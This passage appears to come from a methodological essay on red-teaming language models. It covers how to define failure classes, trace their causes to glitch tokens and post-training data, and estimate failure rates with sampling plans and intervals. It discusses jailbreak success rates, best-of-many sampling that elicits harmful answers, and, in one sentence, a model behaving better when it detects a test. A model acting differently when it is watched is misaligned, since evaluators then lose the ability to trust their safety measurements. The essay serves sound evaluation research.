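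Rahn and colleagues use the filter to address this. They say that openly adversarial categories are still useful to developers, but they care more about failures on innocent queries. The filter's threshold lets them choose between the two. The examples about Paris and prison items suggest that the filter works fairly well. However, they left it off when they compared their methods with random sampling, to keep the evaluation simple. An unknown part of the large gaps in the table of scores therefore comes from queries that simply ask for the bad behavior, and there is no equivalent comparison with the filter on.

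It isn't always clear whether a prompt asks for the failure. When users requested advertisements that authentically reflect 1950s attitudes, Llama wrote copy that excluded unmarried women and people of colour. Some readers would call this a serious failure, and others an accurate, if unpleasant, answer. The filter treats such cases as a matter of degree, so whoever sets its threshold partly decides which failure classes exist.

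Long descriptions can also become too narrow. Each added attribute can raise the failure rate while shrinking the class, until the description is close to a single prompt, which is what the method was meant to avoid. Rahn and colleagues acknowledge that queries grow more alike late in a run of Category-Level RL, as the categories become more specific. SliceLine penalises small slices, but the category score does not favour broad categories over narrow ones. Query-Category Iteration provides a crude safeguard by using only five attributes in each description. That may be a good reason to prefer it even where its scores are lower.

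Their experiments with removing attributes help show which parts of a description matter. For the Spring Festival essays, they repeatedly dropped the attribute whose loss reduced the failure rate least. They dropped the requirement that the query be concise first, then the one about length, then the Chinese language, then the casual style. Someone who wanted a shorter description could stop removing attributes when the rate began to fall sharply.

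### What an average score can hide

The searches rank categories by average score, so they can miss a category whose failures are rare but severe. Suppose one category produces 16 mildly bad responses that each score 1. Another produces 15 harmless responses that each score −2 and one terrible response that scores 12. The averages are 1 and about −1.1, so the searches rank the first category higher. That is reasonable if the failure is a tasteless joke, but not if the terrible response contains instructions for a weapon.

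A middling average can also come from a mix of severe failures and good answers, in which case it describes no response well. The best category that Query-Category Iteration found for abuse is such a mix. Its average was 3.4, but its median response scored 6.1 and its worst 8.7, while its lowest-scoring response, at −3.7, was a kind reply to a student whose parents had made them change subject. A better description might separate the two groups.

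Rahn and colleagues also plot the 20th and 80th percentiles of the scores, to show that their categories are strong by measures other than the average. The 20th percentile helps check that a category's average doesn't come from a few extreme responses. The 80th is less useful for finding rare disasters, because about three of the 16 responses lie above it and one terrible response would leave it unchanged. Severe cases influence both searches, because one trains on the worst response in each category and the other builds its descriptions from the worst responses so far. But the final ranking is by the average, so a category with one disaster in 16 responses could drop out at that stage.

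Failure rates similarly don't show how severe each failure is. The judge in the Paris experiment answered yes or no, so a passing remark about migrants counts the same toward the 29.2% as an answer devoted to them. Publishing the worst few responses next to the rate would take almost no extra work, since the program has already generated them.

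## The view that a failure class needs a common cause

On the causal view, inputs belong to the same failure class only if the model fails on them for the same reason, and that reason determines which untried inputs also belong. Rahn and colleagues could produce bad answers about Paris on demand, but they didn't know why that combination of language, city and format produced them, so on this view they had not yet identified a failure class.

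People who hold this view distrust grouping failures by how similar the inputs are, because similar inputs can fail for different reasons and dissimilar ones for the same reason, as with the requests about theft and drugs. Removing one cause may therefore fix only some of the failures in a cluster of similar inputs, along with some outside it.

A shared cause can also cover a wide range of failures. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that many safety failures share two causes, both from how developers train models.

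### The odd tokens

The best worked example began with *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, in which Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported a set of strings that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. One reliable response was to insult Watkins. Many of the strings also made GPT-3 vary its output at a setting that should always produce the same one.

Each string is a single token, one of the units that a language model reads. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers start from very small units and merge neighbouring ones using rules learned from a sample of text, so a string that is common in the sample can become a single token. The language model then learns an embedding for each token during training, often from a different collection of text.

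This suggests that the failures may occur when a string was common in the tokenizer's sample but rare or absent in the model's training text, so the model has a token for it but has had little chance to learn what the token means. If so, the class should include ordinary-looking tokens that never appeared in training and exclude odd-looking tokens that appeared often.

### Predicting which tokens will fail

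Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested the hypothesis on tokens nobody had reported. Developers rarely publish their training text, so Land and Bartolo looked for signs of rarity in the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

Many models have one set of embeddings for reading tokens and another for producing them. In these models, a token's input embedding changes only when the token appears in the training text, apart from a common setting called weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step. The embedding of an unused token therefore shrinks towards zero or stays at its small starting value. The indicator is the embedding's length:

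length = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²)

Here e₁ to e_d are the numbers in the embedding, and a short embedding is suspicious.

Other models use the same embeddings for reading and producing tokens. Training then changes all of them at every step, because the model also learns which tokens not to produce. It pushes tokens that are never the right answer in a common direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, called the result u, and measured how far each token's embedding e points away from it:

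distance = 1 − (e · u) ÷ (length of e × length of u)

A distance near 0 is suspicious.

They then took the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each model and wrote repetitive prompts whose obvious continuation was the token itself. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

| Model | Source of its tokenizer | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
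| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

The counts fit the hypothesis well. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different text, and both have more failing tokens than GPT-2. The string "SolidGoldMagikarp" met the strict criterion for failure in both of them but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX has very few failing tokens, while OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer, has many. These models also differ in other ways, but the strings are largely the same, so something other than the strings must explain the difference in counts.

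OLMo allowed a better check because its training data are public, and the indicators closely tracked how often each token appeared in the data. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191, of which 175 were in the suspicious 2% (their table of models gives 178). The failure rate was 17.6% among the suspicious tokens and 0.03% (16 of 48,582) among the rest, which is a clearer baseline than most class claims in red teaming have.

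For StarCoder2, a model for writing code, some tokens could be traced to individual documents. Several long ones came from a single file that repeated Latin filler text to show how long a Java variable name can be.

But the test measures only whether a model can repeat a token, and the original reports also included insults. Rarity explains why the model has no useful representation of the string, but not why it responds with an insult on one occasion and nonsense on another.

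### What later work found

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) later found failing tokens that the weight indicators had missed, by searching for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next. Across ten models, an average of 612 of its first 1,000 guesses were failing tokens, 10.5% more than the best earlier method found. A short embedding is only a sign of the problem, so a developer who screened for nothing else would define the class too narrowly.

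Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested in *GlitchPatch* whether the token or the text causes the failure. A string that has its own token can usually also be spelled with several shorter ones. One of their models described a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", a single token, but correctly described an icon library when the name was split into "fort awesome". Their program replaces each failing token with working tokens that spell the same string. On average, this fixed 85.1% of failing tokens in ten models, so in those cases the string itself was not the problem.

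The program compared up to eight spellings for each token and chose the one that worked best. Splitting each token into the two pieces it was built from fixed only 38% to 44% of them. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the pieces are often rare in training too. But neither figure shows why the original token failed.

The size of the class also depends heavily on the test. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues asked the closely related Llama 3.1 8B to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. The model failed at least one task for 22,026 tokens, or 17% of the vocabulary. For about a quarter of those, it failed only the counting task. Rarity in training is unlikely to explain all 22,026, so the failures found by the broader test probably have several causes.

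Odd vocabulary can come from tokens that were too common in the training data as well as from tokens that were too rare. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes groups of ethically troubling tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B that seem to have been too common.

### Changing one factor at a time

The simplest way to test a proposed cause is to change it and hold everything else fixed. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this with a failure of Claude Haiku 4.5. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", the model said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They reworded a similar question in dozens of ways and ran each version 20 times.

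| Wording | Wrongly says no | Similar wording | Wrongly says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% | Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Does 2+5=7? | 100% | Can 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is 2.0+5=7? | 100% | Is 2+5.0=7? | 5% |

These differences are much too large to be due to chance, but Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in them. A tester can use controlled changes to learn exactly which edits matter and still not know why.

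Red-team failures are more informative when the tester starts with a hypothesis. The training data for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, included data-extraction tasks with headings such as "Context:" that call for one-word answers. Murray and colleagues suspected that the format alone would trigger short answers, so they rewrote 1,500 logic questions in that style without asking for brevity. Tülu's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, apparently because it stopped working through the problems. Another model, Qwen2-7B, barely changed, so the new format had not simply made the questions harder.

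Changing only one thing in an ordinary-language prompt is difficult. When Rahn and colleagues replaced Russian with Ukrainian in the Paris prompts, they also changed the tokens and the sort of person who seemed to be asking. A lower failure rate shows that something about the replacement mattered, but not which changes were responsible.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the cause there. For example, in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used an image generator to produce patches that made an image classifier mistake bees for flies. They adjusted the patches by tracing the effect of each change through the classifier. The patches contained colourful balls, so the researchers guessed that the classifier mistakes a bee for a fly when colourful balls are nearby.

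They tested the hypothesis with a copy/paste attack, which inserts one ordinary photograph into another. When they pasted a traffic light into a picture that the classifier had labeled a bee with 55% confidence, the classifier labeled it a fly with 97% confidence. The result is striking because nobody would expect it without the hypothesis. But the researchers allowed themselves up to ten pasted images for this kind of attack and displayed the pictures on which it worked best, so the result shows that the effect exists but not how common it is.

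Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the process. For each attack, their program made ten artificial patches and recorded the activations (internal values) they produced in the classifier. It then searched 265,457 natural images for the 300 with the most similar activations, tried those 300, and kept the best ten.

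Similar activations only modestly predicted which natural images would work. When the classifier already tended to confuse the two kinds of object, 6.9% of the selected images worked at least half the time. In attempts to make clothing look like traffic-related objects, only one image in 1,000 worked that often, although the artificial patches usually worked. Most of the natural images with similar activations lacked whatever made the artificial patches effective.

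The successful attacks look alike but seem to have at least two kinds of cause. Pasting a cat onto an envelope makes the classifier label the image a carton, which Casper and colleagues attribute to biased training data. Black and white birds make it label images as killer whales, which they attribute to how the classifier represents images. Training on a better-balanced set of photographs might fix the first problem but do little for the second.

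In a copy/paste attack, researchers get the hypothesis from the model's internals but test it by changing only the picture. A more direct experiment changes the internals and leaves the input alone. GlitchEdit does this for the odd tokens by blending a failing token's embedding with those of similar tokens that work. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, it fixed 58.4% of failing tokens on average. This is good evidence that the embedding causes many of the failures. It is weaker evidence about the other 41.6%, because the blend may be a poor substitute for the embedding the token should have had.

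### Tracing failures to training data

A cause inside the model usually has its own cause in training. Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant through post-training, using many separate datasets that each teach a certain behaviour. Murray and colleagues argue that each dataset, or "chunk", also has accidental patterns that the model learns. They call this chunky post-training. They found candidate failures with a search modelled on abstractive red-teaming, then looked for their sources in Tülu 3's published data.

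Their tracing tool starts from a bad response and has a language model describe the response's features. It finds the 1,000 most similar features among the training responses, then counts the features of the prompts paired with those responses. The suspected trigger is the most common prompt feature that also appears in the failing prompt. For example, Tülu sometimes answers formally worded questions with unwanted computer code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, 85% of them in one coding dataset.

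Such a match is only a correlation. A prompt feature can be common among the matches simply because it is common everywhere, as with role-play among the fake court cases. To establish a cause, the researchers had to change the data and retrain the model.

Murray and colleagues did this for another failure. About 250 training examples taught Tülu to reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also rejected true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The team trained versions with different numbers of these rejection examples and of correctly answered questions about real inventors. Removing rejection examples or adding correctly answered questions reduced the wrong denials. All versions still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

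This is about the strongest causal evidence available for a failure class, because the researchers changed the proposed cause and the failure changed with it. But the cause didn't fully predict which cases belonged to the class. Placing other exchanges before the question made wrong denials less common, even when those exchanges were examples of denial.

The retraining experiments also left out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that strengthened some of Tülu's accidental behaviors and weakened others. Outsiders can't run such experiments on Claude or GPT models because the training data are private. Chunky post-training is a reasonable guess about the Paris prompts, but nobody outside Anthropic can test it this way.

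### Weighing several causes

Failures often have more than one cause. Suppose a model gets 8% of plain recipe requests wrong, 10% if the answer must be a table, 20% if it must multiply the quantities by one and a half, and 40% if it must do both. Requiring a table adds 2 percentage points to the failure rate for plain requests but 20 for requests that also require the multiplication.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total by averaging each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added:

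tables: (2 + 20) ÷ 2 = 11 points

multiplication: (12 + 30) ÷ 2 = 21 points

The two values add up to the full rise of 32 points, but they don't measure what a repair would achieve. Fixing the multiplication problem would cut the failure rate on requests with both features by 30 points, not 21, because much of the harm comes from the combination.

Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, applies this calculation to reasoning errors. A language model compares wrong solutions with correct ones and proposes causes for a group of similar problems. The program then adds the proposed causes to problems that the target model had solved and removes them from problems that it had failed. It measures accuracy under the different combinations, and computes

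value of cause i = Σ [s! × (K − s − 1)! ÷ K!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other causes. Here s is the number of causes in S, K is the total number of causes, and v measures the target model's correctness when the causes in the set are present. Yang used five causes per group, which already gives 32 combinations.

Yang repeated the analysis on smaller samples from six groups of problems. The lists of causes overlapped fairly well, with an average score of at least 0.59 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. The rankings were much less stable, with averages from 0.00 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A developer could use such a list to decide what to investigate, but should be wary of relying on the ranking to choose what to fix first.

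Some of the causes are also hard to manipulate in isolation. Two of the highest values, 0.37 and 0.25, went to "Area Calculation", which sounds like a topic, and "Overlooking Constraints", which is something the model does. A tester can't set the latter directly and can only rewrite the problem to make a constraint easier to miss, which may also make the problem harder in other ways. Shapley values also divide the credit only among causes that somebody has proposed, so if the real cause is missing from the list, the others will share its credit.

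### Objections to requiring a cause

Critics of the causal view can say that it is easy to invent a cause for any handful of failures. Each of the eight descriptions of the Portuguese recipe failures could come with a plausible story about training. Casper and colleagues made the same point about their own field in 2021: "Simply developing an interpretation, however, is easy." Chunky post-training is especially open to this objection, because a dataset like Tülu's, with 940,000 examples, will contain some accidental pattern that matches almost any odd behaviour.

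A causal explanation can still be judged by predictions that its rivals don't make. Land and Bartolo's hypothesis identified failing tokens in advance and implied that nearly all the others would work. The explanation about inventors predicted what would happen after retraining. A claim that 250 particular examples cause a particular failure can be refuted, though the general claim that accidental patterns cause failures may be almost impossible to refute.

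A second objection, which extends the security tester's point about quick repairs, is that a warning can be useful before anyone knows the cause. The odd tokens support this, since Rumbelow and Watkins had reported by 14 February 2023 that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched, more than a year before Land and Bartolo published their test.

But the same update said that very strange behaviour was still easy to produce in OpenAI's playground, where developers try out its models. Tang and colleagues cite reports of similar problems in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Knowing the cause suggests how to avoid the problem in the next model, instead of only blocking known strings in one product. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that resembles the training data and checking for undertrained tokens after small test runs.

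A repair based on the right cause can still make the problem worse. Tang and colleagues tried deleting the tokenizer rules that create failing tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this fixed 37% of the failing tokens but broke nearly 10% of those that had worked, because the tokenizer builds some working tokens out of failing ones. Overall, the share of failing tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%.

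## The view that a class claim is an estimate and needs a sampling plan

Tang and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary before and after deleting tokenizer rules, so they could tell that the deletion had backfired. Nobody can test every prompt, so a tester tries some members of a failure class and infers how the rest behave, as a pollster infers a country's opinion from a thousand voters. People who come to red teaming from survey sampling therefore treat a class claim as an estimate of the failure rate in a defined population of inputs. They want testers to say, before they start counting failures, how they will choose the sample.

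On this view, it doesn't matter where the class came from. A cluster, a slice, a generated description or a hunch about training data can each define a population, and the evidence for the claim comes from the sample the tester then draws from it.

### What the plan has to fix

A sampling plan specifies the population, the rule for drawing from it, the judge and the unit of counting. In the invented legal example, the population might be every request in June's usage logs that asks the model to play a character and give legal advice. The tester draws 600 of these at random, two lawyers judge the model's answers, and each answer counts as one unit. If a language model writes the 600 requests instead, the result will depend on which model wrote them, as it did with MULTIMON.

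*BEAVER* (2025), which describes a program for verifying language models, has an unusually explicit sampling plan. It defines a distribution of prompts that covers the attacks and contexts in which someone might pose a request, draws prompts from it independently, and counts a prompt as risky if the model has more than a 10% chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection. The intervals for the resulting rates overlapped, so the test did not show that any model was safer than the others.

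Testers also have to decide whether they want to measure accuracy on the prompts they have or on a wider population of prompts. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, calls these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Running the same 100 prompts a thousand times each would measure the failure rate on those prompts almost exactly, but they would still be a sample of only 100 from the wider population. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions in general.

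The choice of unit matters just as much. If one prompt fails on 45 of 90 tries, while nine others are tried 10 times each and never fail, pooling the attempts gives 45 failures in 180, or 25%. Averaging the failure rates of the ten prompts gives 5%. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, defines these two measures separately. A third measure, the share of prompts that failed at least once, is 10%.

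Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reports a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is more relevant to them, but readers can't calculate it from the card. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

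### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this reasoning to comparisons between models and between attack methods. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the threat model: the criterion for success, the distribution of attackers' goals, and the conditions attackers work under. A comparison requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and that each observed rate measure its own probability accurately (measurement validity).

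Comparing the best of 392 tries with a single try fails on coherence. To see how much repetition alone can achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods and sent them to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 answers per request at a setting that makes the model's word choices very random. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the earlier study, the best jailbreak scored 88% on this model, also with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who proposes a new jailbreak and counts the best of many tries should show that it beats asking the plain question many times.

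The same 160 requests show how validity can fail. The earlier study presented them as violations of AI companies' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues considered one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. Attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-4, which is weak evidence of a safety problem if the model was allowed to answer many of the requests.

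Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply these requirements to red teaming that serves as an "existence proof". The security tester's single reproduced failure needs no sampling plan unless someone uses it to estimate a rate.

### Intervals for a fixed sample

Once the plan is fixed, a confidence interval shows which failure rates are compatible with the count. Many people use the textbook formula

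rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n)

where n is the number of trials. With no failures, the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that it is also too narrow more generally in small samples. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

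The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this. Its upper end is the failure rate that would produce the observed count or fewer 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate that would produce the observed count or more 2.5% of the time. For 4 failures in 328 prompts, Kaur gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Bowyer and colleagues find the exact interval wider than necessary and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, but in red teaming an interval that is slightly too wide is usually safer than one that is too narrow.

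When there are no failures, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. A model that fails at rate p gets through n prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, no failures in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, on the failure rate. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the absence of a side effect in a trial does not imply that the drug is free of it.

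The same arithmetic can check a repair. Suppose a developer retrains the model that got 40% of Portuguese tables wrong, then tests it on 29 fresh requests for Portuguese tables. If the model still failed 10% of the time, it would get all 29 right with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so a clean run rules out a failure rate of 10% or more at 95% confidence. Six clean prompts would rule out the old rate of 40%, but would leave open rates up to 39%. If one of the 29 fails, the upper bound rises to about 15%, and excluding 10% with one failure would have taken 46 prompts. The developer has to choose the sample size in advance, since someone who keeps drawing batches of 29 will eventually get a clean one.

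Comparing a class with its baseline rate takes more data. In the legal example, the model failed on 30 of 600 role-play requests and 10 of 400 others, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. The usual approximate margin of error for such a gap is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 600 + 0.025 × 0.975 ÷ 400) = 0.023

The interval therefore runs from 0.2 to 4.8 points, which only just excludes zero. The true gap could be tiny or almost twice the observed one.

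### Prompts that come in families

All these formulas assume that each prompt is an independent draw. Red teamers often write many variants of one template, and the variants tend to succeed or fail together, so the twentieth variant adds much less information than the first. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family. The correlation ρ is 0 if prompts in the same family are no more likely to share a result than prompts from different families, and 1 if they always share a result. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

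With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one. A test with 520 prompts would then provide as much information as about 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound after a run with no failures would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size in the exact interval is only an approximation, and recommends a model in which the failure rate varies between families.

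In the legal example, even a small correlation between related requests could make the finding inconclusive. If the requests came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect would be 1.9 and the margin of error would grow by a factor of √1.9. The interval for the gap would then run from −0.7 to 5.7 points, which includes zero, so role-play might make no difference.

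Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect in real evaluations. A small language model answered sets of 100 mathematics problems generated from templates. When every problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it rose to 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, but the correlation within software projects for coding tasks was only about 0.04, so testers can't assume a standard value. Qiu recommends estimating the correlation from a pilot or from earlier results, which works better than estimating it from a test with only a few families.

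Attack prompts in a test set are not all independent either. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped the prompts in four adversarial test sets by their embeddings. They estimate that treating all the prompts as independent overstates the effective sample size by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their method assumes that prompts with similar meanings have the same success rate, which is doubtful because models are sensitive to wording.

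Asking the same judge again doesn't help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one test set, ten ratings of an answer from the same language model gave less information than two independent ratings.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper bound doesn't tell readers how much more confident in the model they should be. Kaur addresses this with a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of a result under two hypotheses. Under one, the model fails at an elevated rate p. Under the other, it fails at a lower, acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at p ÷ 2. For a clean run of n prompts,

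likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by this ratio gives the odds after the test. If the ratio is close to 1, the test barely changes the odds.

For a run with exactly one failure, the ratio is

2 × [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

The 2 appears because each prompt is twice as likely to fail under the elevated rate. The table applies both formulas to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. It shows the probability that the model has the elevated rate, given a starting probability of 50%.

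| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | After a clean run | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

A run of 520 prompts with no failures is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%, because a model with the lower rate would almost always pass all 520.

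Kaur also calculates the elevated rate at which a clean run and a single failure move belief by the same amount. If the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, this break-even rate is about ln 2 ÷ n, or 0.133% for 520 prompts. A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean run only when the elevated rate is below that value. At an elevated rate of 1%, the clean run is stronger by a factor of 1.4. Kaur uses this result to argue against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless.

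That comparison is easy to misread because, at a rate of 1%, one failure in 520 is itself evidence that the model is safer, as the first row of the table shows. The elevated rate predicts about five failures and the acceptable rate between two and three, so a single failure fits the acceptable rate better. Kaur acknowledges that this happens at all rates above about 0.27%. The rate must therefore be between 0.133% and 0.27% for a failure to favor the elevated rate and still be outweighed by the clean run.

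On the separate question of whether the model can produce the failure at all, Kaur agrees with the security tester that one reproduced failure is far stronger evidence than a clean run.

### Why an adaptive campaign counts as one trial

In adaptive search, a red teamer uses each answer to decide what to try next. Kaur counts a hundred prompts sent this way by one expert as a single trial, because the prompts depend on one another. *Cortex* counts adaptive attacks the same way. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting the prompts as separate trials.

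This sounds like bad news for red teams, but one campaign can be worth thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

A fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence against a failure rate of 0.1%. Three independent campaigns without a successful attack would reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 729.

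The success rate against acceptable models matters as much as the rate against unsafe ones. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign gives a ratio of 2/3, and five provide less evidence than one campaign of the better kind. A success is even less informative, with a ratio of 1.06 (0.9 ÷ 0.85). If the method succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, neither result helps tell them apart. An attack success rate of 90% is consistent with all three cases, so it isn't enough to determine how informative the attack is.

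To estimate the first percentage, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the weakness. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. The second percentage is harder to estimate because someone has to establish that a comparison model is acceptable. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and no published campaign has been shown to discriminate as sharply as 90% against 10%.

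### Which claims a clean result supports

Kaur turns the analysis into a table of the claims a clean run supports. Each column is a failure rate that someone might worry about, and each entry is the number of independent prompts that must run without a failure to support a claim about that rate.

| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below a stated upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
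| The odds of the elevated rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A developer who runs 520 prompts without a failure can claim a tenfold reduction in the odds of a 1% failure rate. For failure rates of 0.1% or below, the same run supports only an upper bound of 0.57%. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical limit for a test, which is too few to support even a twofold claim at a rate of 0.001%.

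How far the odds should fall depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, they need to fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts for a failure rate of 1% and more than 92,000 for a rate of 0.01%.

Comparisons between two models, which the table doesn't cover, need far larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. A test using AdvBench would detect that fall only 23% of the time. So a developer who tests an old and a new version on AdvBench and finds no significant difference has learned very little about whether the new one is better.

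These numbers assume that the trials are approximately independent and that the judge stays the same. Prompts that come in families are less independent and would raise every entry in the table except those in the top row. A stricter judge would change the failure rate by counting more outputs as failures. The failure rates in the column headings are also assumptions, and Kaur says that published estimates for leading models are sparse.

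The two hypotheses also simplify the problem, since a real model could have any failure rate. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one, so reducing the odds that the failure rate is 1% by a factor of ten takes 458 clean prompts. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the elevated one, it would take 255. A developer who cites the table should therefore state both rates.

Kaur adds that a model might behave better when it detects a test, which would make a clean result weaker evidence than the formula implies. A clean run on test prompts also supports no conclusion about real use unless those prompts are related in some known way to the ones used in practice.

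### Failures too rare to sample

Red teamers can reply that the failures they care about would rarely turn up in a random sample. If one query in a million matches Rahn and colleagues' Paris description and 29.2% of those fail, a tester would need about 3.4 million random queries to expect one such failure. A sample of 100,000 would contain none 97% of the time. A random sample that finds no such failures therefore seems a poor reason to distrust the red teamers who found one.

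The objection is right about discovery, but a class doesn't have to be common for a tester to measure it. Once someone has written the Paris description, the tester can treat the queries that match it as the population, and a sample of 100 is enough to distinguish a failure rate of 29% from one of 10%. The red teamer's search can be biased to any degree if a separate sample then measures the result, although measuring many candidate classes creates another problem.

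Sometimes the rare event is the answer instead of the prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 openly harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when they took only its most likely answer, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from that version, and corrected for the difference:

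estimated rate = average of [P(answer from target) ÷ P(answer from unsafe version)] × h

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time and is 5,000 times as likely as the target model to give each of them. Of 500 samples, about 250 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000. The estimate is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

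An accurate failure rate for one prompt may not predict the rates for similar prompts. When Angell and colleagues reworded a request about spreading xenophobia in 25 ways, Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for the worst version. A class claim therefore needs a sample of prompts as well as a sample of answers.

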